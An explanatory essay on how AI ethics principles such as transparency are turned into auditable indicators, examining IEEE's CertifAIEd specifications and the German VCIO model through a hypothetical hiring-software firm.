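# Turning AI ethics principles into indicators that organisations can be audited against

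## From ethical principles to things an auditor can check

AI ethics principles are general demands on artificial intelligence and the people who build and use it, for example that a system be transparent, fair and safe, or that someone be accountable for what it does. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many such principles since about 2016. Developers can learn from them what to care about, but the principles don't specify which records an auditor should open, which tests to run, or what result would count as a failure. Researchers and standards bodies have therefore looked for ways to break principles into smaller things that someone can check. Their methods include certification schemes, such as the one run by the engineers' association IEEE, written arguments backed by evidence, and public scorecards of AI companies.

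A hypothetical firm sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a few hundred applications, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top thirty. The firm lists transparency among the values on its website and wants to show that it lives up to it. It could publish its source code, but an applicant ranked 31st would not learn from the code why they were placed there. It could instead send every applicant a short explanation, but a regulator would still not know where the training data came from. Both measures could count as transparency, and the firm cannot tell from the word alone which one it should choose.

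### The wave of guidelines and its critics

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covered 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; the rest came from universities, professional societies, international bodies and other organisations. A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), covered 200 guidelines and recommendations.

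No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The issuers agreed less on what these principles meant. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the system's limitations, the data it uses, the evidence for using AI at all, or the money invested in it. The main proponents of audits were data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while private companies tended to propose technical solutions. Few issuers defined responsibility, and issuers disagreed about whether it falls on developers, designers, institutions or the industry.

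Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned against taking this for a consensus. The popular AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argued that medicine could make its principles work because it has things AI development lacks. Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient legal duties. They can draw on centuries of debate about what a good doctor does. They also have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and they rarely have to reason directly from "autonomy" because hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents already settle most of what it requires. Finally, a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, whereas a software developer in most countries needs no licence, so expulsion from a professional body has little effect.

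*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) is harsher. It calls the principles meaningless because a company can define a word like "justice" to fit a product it has already designed, isolated because neither the technology industry nor computer science teaching pays ethics much attention, and toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. One of Munn's examples is the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its own AI principles. The council had no power to veto a project.

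Munn also cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software developers and students to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group. He then cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies, a small sample, where all the participants called ethics important but all said no when asked whether their own development work took it into account. The experiment's result is consistent with a meta-analysis cited by Mittelstadt, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

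Ethical principles can shape proposed law, so calling them "useless" still goes too far. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) traces how the European Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines in April 2019 with an assessment list attached. From that June, the Commission tested the list through day-long interviews at about 50 companies, two surveys and an online forum for comments. In 2020 it based the legal obligations it proposed for high-risk AI systems on the guidelines' seven key requirements. Stix coordinated the expert group while writing the paper and so is not neutral, but the route from principle to proposed law is documented. Even Munn ends by recommending narrower work on accuracy and auditing, including standard documents that describe a dataset's origins and limits, which is close to what the makers of indicators are trying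 to do.

### Why an auditor cannot use a principle as it stands

Some of the difficulty is philosophical, because people can interpret words such as fairness and dignity in conflicting ways, each rationally and in good faith. Mittelstadt borrows the term "essentially contested concepts" for such words. One employer may think a fair ranking shortlists the same proportion of male and female applicants, while another may think it ignores sex. The same software can pass under one interpretation and fail under the other.

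On Mittelstadt's account, therefore, nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle alone. Someone has to decide at each step, considering the technology, its use and local norms, and each decision needs its own justification. The fact that 73 of 84 guidelines endorse transparency does not justify any particular item on a transparency checklist, because the organisations that issued those guidelines never agreed to that item.

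Principles also conflict with each other. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers who want to remove bias call for larger and more diverse datasets, while protecting privacy means giving people more control over their data. The ranking firm would face this conflict because it needs applicants' ages to find out whether its software marks down older people, but under a strict reading of privacy it should never collect ages. Following a single principle can also have conflicting effects. If the firm publishes its exact scoring rule, applicants can use it to contest a bad score, but also to tailor their next application. There is no accepted order of priority for settling such cases.

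Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, work from Australia's national AI principles, which they treat as close enough to the many others around the world. Under the transparency principle, people should know when an AI system significantly affects them and be able to find out when they are dealing with one. Under the contestability principle, they should have a timely process for challenging the system's use or output. An auditor visiting the ranking firm would have to decide whether a line in an employer's privacy notice is enough evidence that applicants know, and how many days "timely" allows, because the principles don't specify either.

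### Indicators, audits, certificates and assurance

An indicator is a question or measurement that people use as a sign of how far an organisation or system meets a principle. "Does the employer tell applicants that software will rank them?" is an indicator of transparency. Another is the percentage of applicants who knew this when a researcher asked them afterwards. Each is only a sign, and an employer can do well on one and badly on the other.

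An audit is a systematic check of an organisation or system against stated criteria, carried out by the firm's own staff or by outsiders. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues acknowledge that AI principles are vague but propose that, without a more formal standard, a company's internal auditors check a system against its declared principles before release. The auditors would start by asking how the system could fail to meet each principle.

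Certification is a formal statement, usually by a third party, that an organisation or product met stated criteria at the time of assessment. Software can change after that assessment. If the firm earns a certificate in March and retrains its ranking model in April, the model employers use in May has not been certified.

Assurance is the broader practice of using evidence to give other people justified confidence in a system. Audits and certificates can both provide it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is a person's estimate of that trustworthiness. People may distrust a sound system or rely on a bad one. Good assurance makes their trust better match the system's trustworthiness, sometimes by reducing that trust.

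Indicators also differ in what they describe. A process indicator describes what an organisation does or documents, for instance whether the firm records every change to its model. Other indicators describe how the system behaves, such as whether the software gives an application the same rank when someone submits it twice. An outcome indicator describes what happens to people, such as how many rejected applicants asked for an explanation and how many of them got one. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction between evidence from the development process and evidence from the product, but neither category covers what happens to applicants.

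The distinction matters because good results at one level need not carry over to the next. The firm could have an excellent disclosure policy, and software that writes a clear explanation for every rank, while the employers who buy the software never forward the explanations to applicants. A reviewer who read the policy and tested the software would find nothing wrong. Process indicators are also the easiest to collect because the firm already holds the documents, whereas evidence of outcomes has to come from employers and from applicants whom the firm never meets.

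### What three parties would ask the ranking firm

Much depends on who is asking. The questions below all fall under transparency on some ordinary reading of the word.

| Who asks | Question | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Did software rank my application, and did anyone plan to tell me? | The organisation |
| Applicant | What information about me went into the ranking? | The system |
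| Applicant | Why did I end up below the cut? | The system |
| Applicant | If I challenge the result, does a person look again, and do challenges ever succeed? | People |
| Employer | What data did the firm train the software on, and for which kinds of job did it test it? | The organisation |
| Employer | If two applications differ only in the name or postcode, does the rank change? | The system |
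| Employer | Will the firm warn us before it changes the model? | The organisation |
| Regulator | Who at the firm answers for its disclosures, and who checks them? | The organisation |
| Regulator | Can the software reproduce the rank that a given applicant received on a given day? | The system |
| Regulator | How many rejected applicants asked for an explanation, and how many received one? | People |

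The applicant's questions and the employer's barely overlap. A firm that answered all of the employer's questions and none of the applicant's could truthfully call itself transparent to its customers. Whoever drafts the checklist therefore makes an ethical decision when choosing which questions become indicators, and Mittelstadt thinks decisions of this kind need separate justification. Commercial interest also affects the choice, because the firm will want to keep its ranking method from competitors. The IEEE scheme treats that wish as an "inhibitor" of transparency.

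### A crowded field

Firms can find plenty of ready-made help. Only 4 of the 22 early sets of guidelines that Hagendorff surveyed in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) mention certifying AI products, while 17 cover privacy, but the supply of help has grown since then. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* may be the largest public list. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools in it on 17 July 2025, including 24 trust or quality marks, which label an AI system as trustworthy if it meets certain criteria.

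More of the tools serve transparency than any other objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few deal with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The ranking firm would therefore find more tools for disclosing information about its software (transparency) than for making an individual decision understandable (explainability), such as why an applicant ended up below the cut. Papademas and colleagues suggest that organisations put disclosure first because they find it more feasible.

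Most of the indicators apply at the stages that the OECD calls "Verify & Validate" and "Operate & Monitor", when the system already exists. Far fewer cover planning, design or data collection. A late check can catch that a candidate's ranking changes with their postcode. But it is a bad time to discover that the training data came from one employer's past hires, because fixing that may mean rebuilding the model. The indicators are also intended mainly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and much less often for policymakers and the public sector.

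The number of working methods for checking a principle must be a good deal smaller than 938, because the OECD counts as a tool almost anything that helps to make AI more trustworthy, from program code to staff workshops. Anyone can submit an entry, and an automated process adds popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. ChatGPT assigns some of the category labels, which people then review, and Papademas and colleagues used the labels without recoding them. The OECD's secretariat checks submissions for accuracy, but the organisation states that it does not vet or endorse the tools. Entries added in June 2026 include a kit for testing AI systems with hostile prompts, which an auditor could use, and an application that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings, which has little to do with auditing AI. The count does show how much activity there is around trustworthy AI, and roughly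 where it concentrates.

Few people have tested whether the tools do any good. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative laboratory studies of usability, meaning whether practitioners could work with the tool. Most did not examine effectiveness, by which Berman and colleagues mean whether using the tool changes how people develop AI or what the resulting systems do.

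Ineffective tools may do harm by creating a false sense of confidence, as Kaye and Dixon (2023) warn in *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum review of 18 tools published by governments and multilateral bodies. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools contained "faulty fixes", such as measurement methods unsuited to use outside the setting they came from. Eighteen is a small set, and the reviewers used their own judgement of what counts as faulty. Even so, a government's name on a tool is weak evidence that the tool works, and the ranking firm would do well to ask for the test results before adopting one.

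## The IEEE certification scheme: drivers and inhibitors

The ranking firm could apply for a certificate from IEEE, which also publishes technical standards. In 2018, IEEE launched a scheme to certify the ethics of AI products, the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), which it now runs as CertifAIEd. An assessor checks a product against a set of requirements, and a product that passes may carry the CertifAIEd mark.

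To turn a principle into requirements, IEEE's experts identified the factors that help an organisation live up to it, which they call drivers, and those that get in the way, which they call inhibitors. For transparency, capable governance is a driver and the wish to protect trade secrets is an inhibitor. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* explains that the experts included inhibitors because staffing, management, technical limits and cultural change can all frustrate good intentions. Including them is sensible because a list of good practices alone would give an auditor no reason to look for a motive to hide something.

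### How experts chose the factors

ECPAIS began with transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and added privacy later. In September 2019 its members drafted bias assessments of two products, one that sorts customers' emails and one that analyses the sentiment of a text. Both assessments are listed in the bibliography of IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias*. *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (Hessami, 2024) mentions pilot projects in community and financial services and a fifth set of criteria, on responsible governance, whose inhibitors include partisanship and apathy. IEEE's current descriptions of the scheme cover only the other four principles.

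Volunteers did most of the work. For each principle, IEEE formed a group of people from law, computer science, auditing and other professions. According to IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability*, the accountability group held 16 workshops to collect ideas and then drew a diagram of the factors that help or harm accountability. The bias and privacy groups also held 16 workshops each. Some groups were small. IEEE names 17 members for transparency, but its *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* names only five. The listed backgrounds are all professional. That is awkward because IEEE warns in the bias specification against guessing affected people's priorities instead of consulting them.

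Ali Hessami, the technical editor of all four specifications and the scheme's "process architect", had earlier developed a method called Weighted Factors Analysis. Experts using it map the drivers and inhibitors of a goal, break them down into smaller factors and weight each factor's influence. IEEE's diagrams follow the same pattern, so they are probably based on his method. But IEEE does not name the method when describing the workshops, and the published tables contain no weights. The groups may have used the whole method or only its way of mapping factors.

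The maps record what a few informed people thought. The groups consulted other frameworks, such as the European expert group's guidelines and the OECD's principles, to check that they had missed nothing, but they present no data showing that organisations with a given driver are more transparent.

### Inside the transparency specification

IEEE lists six drivers and three inhibitors of transparency. "AIS" stands for autonomous intelligent system, its term for an AI system.

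| Factor | Meaning | Published requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: organisational governance | The organisation has the capability, processes and good faith to be transparent | 1 |
| Driver: clarity of operations | It explains what the system does and where people will use it | 4 |
| Driver: awareness of AIS interaction | People know when they are dealing with an AI system | 3 |
| Driver: confidence in system behaviour | The system behaves predictably, and someone logs when it does not | 8 |
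| Driver: accessible control and feedback | People can see and control how the system uses their data | 4 |
| Driver: upholding ethical integrity | The organisation keeps attending to transparency throughout the system's life | 2 |
| Inhibitor: behavioural obfuscation | Side effects stay hidden, by design or neglect, or someone tries to deceive people | 1 |
| Inhibitor: concern with liability | The provider discloses the bare minimum because it worries about its exposure | 4 |
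| Inhibitor: protection of trade secrets | The organisation discloses too little in order to protect its intellectual property | 1 |

IEEE calls each requirement an ethical foundational requirement (EFR). Of the 28 published EFRs, 26 are mandatory ("normative") and two, on simulating and modelling how people will use the system, are recommended ("instructive"). Only six of the 28 belong to inhibitors.

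These 28 make up Level 1 of IEEE's transparency criteria, which have three levels of detail. IEEE has published only Level 1, but assessments use all three, so the public document leaves out most of the detailed criteria.

Before an assessment, the assessor rates the product as low, medium or high impact, according to the risks it poses to people's health, welfare, safety and values. A low-impact product must meet the fewest requirements, while a product likely to harm someone's wellbeing must meet all of them.

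The published tables apply this idea oddly. IEEE marks every published transparency requirement as applying even at low impact, but every published accountability requirement as high impact. Read literally, the tables require a low-impact product to log its output for every input and regularly send the logs to a central server, but they do not require a human who can intervene in its operation. The unpublished levels may correct this.

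IEEE also assigns each requirement to "duty holders", who can be the developer, the integrator who assembles the system from components, the operator who runs it, the maintainer or the regulator. It assigns all 28 requirements to all five groups, so the table leaves unclear whether the ranking firm, which develops the software, or the employers, who operate it, must tell applicants about it. When both hold the duty, each can easily leave it to the other.

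### The evidence and the score

For each factor, the specification lists evidence that the organisation must present. Most of it is documents, such as organisation charts, design specifications, user manuals, policies and audit reports. Some of it describes the system, including input and output logs and accuracy figures, but very little describes what happens to people.

The assessor then judges the evidence in two ways. One is an overall finding, which is either that there are no critical findings on the mandatory requirements or that some areas need attention. The other is a score from 1 to 5:

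| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Excels baseline requirements |
| 4 | Sustains baseline requirements |
| 3 | Meets baseline requirements (the usual pass mark) |
| 2 | Needs improvement |
| 1 | Does not meet requirements |

IEEE allows a higher pass mark for especially risky elements, and the scale may vary from one requirement to another. One factor in the bias specification, for example, is scored from 0 to 2. The published part does not explain what evidence separates "sustains" from "meets", so one assessor could award a 4 where another would award a 3 for the same manuals and logs.

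The rule for combining results (aggregation) is also missing. Suppose the ranking firm scores 5 for telling users that they are dealing with AI, 4 for letting them opt out, and 1 for letting them challenge a decision. The firm passes with 3.3 if the assessor averages the scores, but fails with 1 if the lowest score decides. Averaging lets good results offset a bad one, which is called compensation. IEEE describes the overall score only as an "aggregate" of lower-level goals, which fits either rule.

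The separate finding on mandatory requirements might prevent such a pass, since the ability to challenge a decision is mandatory. That depends on what counts as "critical", which the published specification does not define. IEEE labels "areas requiring attention" as a fail in the governance row of its bias table, but the transparency table has no such label.

### From enquiry to certificate

IEEE describes four phases: enquiry, ethics profiling, assessment, and certification. In the enquiry, the firm and IEEE's experts agree on the scope of the work. If the scope covers only the ranking software, nobody will examine the notices that employers send to applicants, which are where an applicant would learn about the software.

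Profiling determines the product's impact and which criteria apply. IEEE's *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?*, the page advertising its course for assessors, lists tasks that include writing a "concept of operations" (an account of how people will use the system), identifying the stakeholders and finding out what they value. An employer might care most about being able to defend a shortlist, and an applicant about learning why they were left off it. The assessor matches such values to requirements, then selects and adapts the requirements and the evidence.

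The ranking firm should expect a high rating, because an unfair rejection can harm someone's welfare. IEEE also lists human resources decisions among the uses that need human review throughout the system's life. It considers a fire alarm to need focused review at the design stage and liability for faults afterwards. Adapting the requirements to the product is therefore reasonable, but it means that two hiring products with the same mark may have met different requirements.

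During the assessment, the firm gathers its evidence, receives feedback and submits a Case for Ethics, a document explaining how the product meets the criteria. An authorised certifier then reviews the document and related material and writes a report, sometimes with suggestions for improvement. If the certifier confirms the results, they issue the certificate, grant the mark and add the firm to a registry.

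The certifier is independent of the firm, but the case is the firm's own account of itself, so much of the assessment's reliability depends on whether anyone else supplies evidence. Under "upholding ethical integrity", IEEE asks for any existing outside studies and for interviews with employees, business partners, suppliers and, where relevant, clients. Job applicants are not on that list, but an assessor could add them during profiling, and should do so for this product.

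### Telling applicants about the software

The driver "awareness of AIS interaction" comes closest to answering an applicant's first question, whether software ranked the application. IEEE attaches three mandatory requirements to it. Users must know what type of product they are dealing with and whether it contains AI, be able to opt out, and be able to challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently".

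It is unclear whether the user is the recruiter, who operates the software and so knows about it, or the applicant, who never touches it. IEEE describes the driver as applying to an AI agent that a reasonable person might mistake for a human being, which fits a chatbot better than a ranking program. A firm that wanted an easy pass could argue that its only users are recruiters. IEEE's bias specification defines end users as the people the system affects, and the assessor should insist on that definition here.

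If the assessor does insist, the firm must show that it gives people reasonable information and has a way to deliver it before use, a way to record their consent, an opt-out and a procedure for challenges. IEEE accepts terms and conditions or a web pop-up for delivering the information. The firm could satisfy much of this with one paragraph in the terms of the application form and a tick box beneath it. An applicant could then tick the box without reading the paragraph, and so acknowledge the software without knowing anything about it.

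The procedure for challenges has a similar weakness. The requirement is that challenges work, but the listed evidence shows only that a mechanism exists, so an email address that nobody monitors would count. To test whether the mechanism works, the assessor would have to ask how many applicants used it, how long they waited and how many rankings changed. The assessor could also submit a test complaint. The specification does not forbid these checks, and the unpublished criteria may even require them, but the published evidence list can be complete without them.

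### Looking for a fear of lawsuits

The inhibitor "concern with liability" covers a provider that discloses as little as possible because it worries about legal or financial exposure. The concern is realistic, because if the ranking firm published a test showing that its software marks down older applicants, those applicants' lawyers could use it against the firm.

IEEE turns the inhibitor into four mandatory requirements. The organisation should put transparency above concern for legal exposure "at all levels", provide adequate transparency in its user documents, and state in the manual who is responsible for what. The fourth requirement is the "presence" of legal cases about the product's transparency, but the evidence listed for this row includes the absence of such cases. Read literally, the two contradict each other. IEEE presumably meant that a firm should declare any cases it has.

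Even with that correction, an empty court record is poor evidence of openness. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to sue over it. A secretive firm may have no cases for that reason, while a firm that explains its rankings gives rejected applicants material to contest them. A firm that started selling last month has no cases either. If the assessor counts the absence of cases in a firm's favour, the score may reward the secrecy that this row is meant to detect.

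The other evidence is mixed. IEEE asks for adequate insurance, which might make a firm less afraid to disclose, but a secretive firm can buy it too. Details of past insurance claims are more useful, because another organisation has handled them and probably kept records. The firm's lawyers must also commit in advance to putting transparency first, but they can sign such a promise the day before the assessment. A better test would be to find a case where a lawyer advised against a disclosure and ask what the managers did, although the firm might refuse to share confidential legal advice.

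### Looking for trade secrecy

IEEE does not allow an organisation to use the protection of trade secrets or other intellectual property to justify minimising or avoiding transparency. As evidence, it asks for a "best practice" document that explains the organisation's choices and compromises and puts transparency ahead of protecting intellectual property.

The ranking firm keeps its exact scoring rule private. It can say that applicants could tailor their applications to a published rule, or that competitors could copy it. The first reason is a legitimate worry about the quality of the rankings, but IEEE prohibits keeping the rule private for the second. If the firm's managers acted for the second reason, they can still write down the first, and the assessor cannot tell from the document which one decided the matter.

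The document also covers only the omissions that the firm chooses to mention. Suppose the firm discloses that it withholds its scoring rule but never mentions that it trained the software on one employer's past hires. An assessor who checks the stated compromises will not learn about the training data. To find this omission, the assessor would have to list what the firm's engineers know about the system, compare that with what the firm tells employers and applicants, and ask for the reason behind each gap.

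The third inhibitor, behavioural obfuscation, raises the same problem more clearly. IEEE asks for logs of system behaviour that may affect third parties, disclosure of any obfuscation, and "no evidence of attempts to cover them up", but a successful cover-up leaves no such evidence.

In all three cases, IEEE identifies a reason to hide something and responds by requiring a declaration or documentation, but the party with that reason writes most of the documents. The requirements are still useful, because a manager who signs a false declaration takes a risk that a silent manager does not, and employees and customers can cite a written commitment when the firm breaks it. But a firm under strong pressure to conceal can usually produce the required documents, so a pass is weak evidence that the pressure is absent, and the requirements are better at guiding honest firms than at detecting dishonest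 ones.

### Accountability, bias and privacy

The other three specifications follow the same plan, with different factors.

| Principle | Drivers | Inhibitors | Levels of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Governance; clarity of operations; human oversight; user interactions; upholding an ethical profile | Random and systematic errors; rubber stamping; inadequate or missing records | 2 |
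| Algorithmic bias | Governance; clarity of operations; fit with the context; justified use of protected characteristics; monitoring; maintaining an acceptable bias profile | Lack of transparency about the process | 3 |
| Privacy | Governance; clarity of operations; ethical design; human oversight; user awareness; maintaining privacy; decommissioning | Overreaching inferences; pressure from authorities; accidental exposure; malicious exposure; systemic vulnerability | 2 |

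Governance and clarity of operations come first in all four lists, and much of the evidence for them overlaps. For every principle, the evidence for governance includes an organisation chart showing who is responsible for what. In the accountability table, IEEE asks for such a chart again under human oversight and under rubber stamping. A firm with a good chart can therefore get credit for it in several places, so the scores are less independent than they look.

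The inhibitors differ in kind, which affects how easily an assessor can detect them. Concern with liability is a motive, malicious exposure is an attacker's action, and missing records are the lack of a good practice. Documents are excellent evidence of whether a firm keeps records, since an assessor can ask to see them. They are also useful for random errors, where IEEE wants the firm to measure the number and severity of incidents and how fast it can respond in an emergency. Documents provide much less evidence of a firm's motives.

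Rubber stamping is an inhibitor that also endangers the certification scheme itself. IEEE defines it as making minimal effort to follow the letter of an ethical requirement, rather than its spirit, in order to conform or appear to conform. The remedy is an ethics policy that the organisation can implement, measure and communicate, plus regular attention from the board. Evidence that these are in place includes organisation charts, annual reports, minutes of board meetings on ethics, a named person in charge and a register of ethical issues.

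A firm that was only rubber-stamping would produce the same evidence. Its board could put ethics on every agenda, note the item in the minutes and move on quickly. The questionnaires that business partners and other interested outsiders fill in are harder to stage. An employer, for example, could report whether the firm ever fixed a problem the employer had raised. The firm might still pick friendly respondents, so the assessor should choose who responds. The minutes would also be more informative if they recorded a decision that cost the firm money.

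The bias specification lists only one inhibitor but could have listed more. For example, a firm that can get one employer's hiring records cheaply has a commercial reason to train on them. IEEE does handle secrecy better here than in the transparency specification. An organisation must not cite intellectual property to block investigations into bias, and must answer requests for access in terms the requester can understand. The evidence includes a procedure for handling these requests in good faith. An assessor who samples ten past requests and reads the replies can see how the firm behaved without needing to know its motives.

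The same specification offers a way to resolve the conflict over applicants' ages, which the firm needs to check for age bias. The firm may use a protected characteristic if it documents the purpose, shows that it explored alternatives and explains what would probably happen without the data. IEEE is less definite about how much bias is too much. The firm chooses and justifies its own thresholds for intervening, which leaves the hardest ethical question to the firm and its assessor. IEEE accepts that a system cannot avoid bias completely, so the firm has to choose some threshold, but the public has no published limit to compare it with.

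For privacy, IEEE includes an external factor, the power of governments to demand access to data. The organisation must provide its published policy on such demands as evidence. For overreaching inferences, it must do market research on what people expect the system to infer about them. This is one of the few places where the published evidence comes from the people whose data the system uses. A similar survey of job applicants would considerably improve the transparency specification.

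### Who uses the scheme

The best-known customer is the City of Vienna, which IEEE presents as the first city in the world to earn the mark. Peter Weinelt, the city's deputy director general, says on IEEE's website that data security and data protection must come first in AI, and that the city therefore had its program certified. IEEE also links to an account by a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's utility company. These accounts come from the certifier and its customer, and are reasonable evidence that the city valued the certification, but residents' experience of the software would need a separate check.

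Counts of assessors vary. Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*, which concerns a separate rating scheme, gives 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. IEEE's course page lists about 184, and another IEEE page lists about 305. IEEE's *Certificate of Recognition* for one assessor is valid for two years, so lapsed credentials could explain the difference. However, neither list is dated, so they don't establish that the number has declined.

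The number of certified products would be a better measure of uptake, but it is harder to establish. IEEE links to a registry from its page on product certification but gives no total there. No independent study seems to have compared certified products with similar uncertified ones, or tested whether two assessors would give the same product the same score. After eight years, the scheme has trained a fair number of people, but there is little public evidence of what its certificates achieve.

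An employer comparing hiring products could also easily mistake a cheaper IEEE logo for the certificate. IEEE now licenses a logo reading "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" to qualified lead assessors, who can carry out a basic review of a product without the full certification. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification, but it also advertises them as proof of a company's dedication to ethical AI. A new lead assessor pays $999 a year for the licence, the company pays $499 a year for a place in a registry of assessed products, and an upgrade to certification costs $2,999.

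### The small print and the unpublished criteria

The transparency specification carries a prominent warning that it is not an IEEE "consensus standard document". IEEE states that the ideas in it are the authors' own views and disclaims any warranty of its accuracy, effectiveness or completeness. The other three specifications carry the same notice. Some of this is ordinary legal caution, but it fits awkwardly with the marketing on IEEE's website, where IEEE invites companies to "prove that your AI-enabled products are trustworthy, transparent, and responsibly designed".

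IEEE also acknowledges that a certificate may become outdated as technology, law and public expectations change. In its accountability specification, IEEE expects a certification to become steadily less effective during its period of validity unless someone updates it. The ranking firm's model may change faster than technology, law or public expectations, so an employer should ask which version the certifier examined.

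IEEE does not explain in the specifications why it withholds the detailed criteria, but it could defend the decision. Firms that know every question in advance may prepare answers instead of improving their products. Detailed criteria also need interpretation, and an untrained reader might use them to declare a product ethical after a brief assessment. Developing and updating the criteria costs money, and IEEE can recover some of it by selling courses and assessments.

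The argument about preparation is the weakest of these, because the firms can see the criteria. According to IEEE, the company's own team reviews the criteria before the assessment and starts matching its product to them. IEEE also advertises that trainees on the $1,995 course for assessors work with the full sets. Anyone who has passed the introductory course and its exam can enrol, so the ranking firm could send an employee. Applicants, journalists and researchers cannot easily see the criteria, though they have no certificate to gain by gaming them.

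Secrecy also makes the certificate hard to interpret. If the ranking firm displays a mark for transparency, a rejected applicant cannot find out whether the firm had to explain individual rankings or only publish a summary of the design. Researchers cannot test whether the detailed criteria identify more transparent products. Keeping most of its transparency criteria private is also awkward for IEEE, which tells others not to use intellectual property as a reason to avoid transparency.

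IEEE could keep charging for training and assessment while publishing the criteria. A smaller step would be to publish each certificate with the requirements the assessor selected and the evidence and score for each. An employer could then see, for example, that a hiring product scored 5 for its documentation and 2 for letting applicants challenge a decision.

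## The VCIO model: from values to graded observables

The developers of VCIO, a German method, have published its detailed criteria and its way of combining scores, whereas outsiders cannot see most of IEEE's detailed criteria or how its assessors combine their scores. VCIO is named after its four levels (values, criteria, indicators and observables), and its "values" are what most other frameworks call principles. An assessor answers a fixed list of questions about an AI system, grades each answer from A (best) to G (worst), and averages the grades into one letter for each value, such as transparency or privacy.

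The VCIO model comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, whose 17 members included philosophers, computer scientists and engineers. The group wanted to give AI products a label like the energy label on a refrigerator, with a separate letter grade for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

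### The four levels

| Level | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Expresses a general ethical concern | Transparency |
| Criterion | Defines when a system fulfils or violates the value | Intelligibility |
| Indicator | Gives a sign of whether the system meets the criterion, usually as a question | Do the explanations adequately inform the people the system affects? |
| Observable | Gives one possible answer, with a grade | "Yes, but without participation of the affected persons" (C) |

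Most criteria need several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria.

The group wanted to combine requirements for the system with requirements for how organisations build and use it. System requirements are easier to verify and to compare between products. Process requirements work better where values are disputed or settings are unusual, but the group warned that they may encourage "fig leaf behaviour" by vendors, especially large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

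### One lake, two readings of phosphate

The group's main philosophical claim is that no level follows logically from the one above it. In its words, "the normative load runs through all four levels". Choosing transparency as a value is an ethical decision, and so are choosing intelligibility as a criterion and deciding which answer deserves a B.

The group illustrates the model with a lake, an example from one of its members, the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Everyone agrees that the lake should have good water. Residents who drink from it judge the water by its quality for drinking, while people who fish there judge it by how well it supports the food chain the fish depend on. Both criteria use the same indicator, the phosphate level, but a low level suits the drinkers better than the fish.

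The residents and the fishers could accept the same precise phosphate reading and still disagree about whether it deserves an A or a D, because they disagree about what the lake is for. More measurement won't settle that, so they have to negotiate, or someone with authority has to choose.

If the claim is right, a checklist's authority must come mainly from the people who wrote it and the reasons they gave, rather than from the value named at the top. Mittelstadt reached much the same conclusion about principles in general, and the group extends it to the grades themselves.

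The group also expects values to conflict with each other. Regulators can rank the values for a particular use after negotiating with the people affected, or users can rank them by their own preferences. The group suggests asking whether a choice keeps later options open and whether people can still judge the decision afterwards. For the ranking firm, collecting applicants' ages is probably the better choice on both tests, because the firm can delete the ages later and nobody could check the rankings for age bias without them, although nobody can undo a leak.

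### Grading the ranking firm on transparency

The 2020 examples covered only three of the six values, and the group described them as work in progress. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a full catalogue, which VDE published as VDE SPEC 90012. The catalogue has five values, 15 criteria and 53 indicators. Fairness replaces justice, and environmental sustainability is now a criterion of fairness.

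Transparency has 12 indicators under four criteria: documentation of the datasets, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and accessibility. Three of the indicators are enough to show how the grading works.

One indicator covers the origin of the data. The ranking firm would earn an A for keeping a structured datasheet that records who collected its training data, how they collected it and what they did with it afterwards. It would earn the same grade if all the data came from one employer's past hires, because the indicator covers only the quality of the record. Another indicator covers the dataset's characteristics, including its potential for bias, but the firm also earns that grade by analysing and documenting them.

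Another indicator concerns explanations for affected people, here the applicants. The firm gets a G if it writes explanations only for recruiters, and a C if it writes some for applicants without consulting them. It can reach an A by designing the explanations around applicants' feedback, for instance by testing drafts with them. The scale sensibly rewards the firm for involving affected people, whom IEEE's published evidence lists mostly leave out. However, the indicator covers only the design of the explanations, so the firm could keep its A even if employers never forwarded any to applicants.

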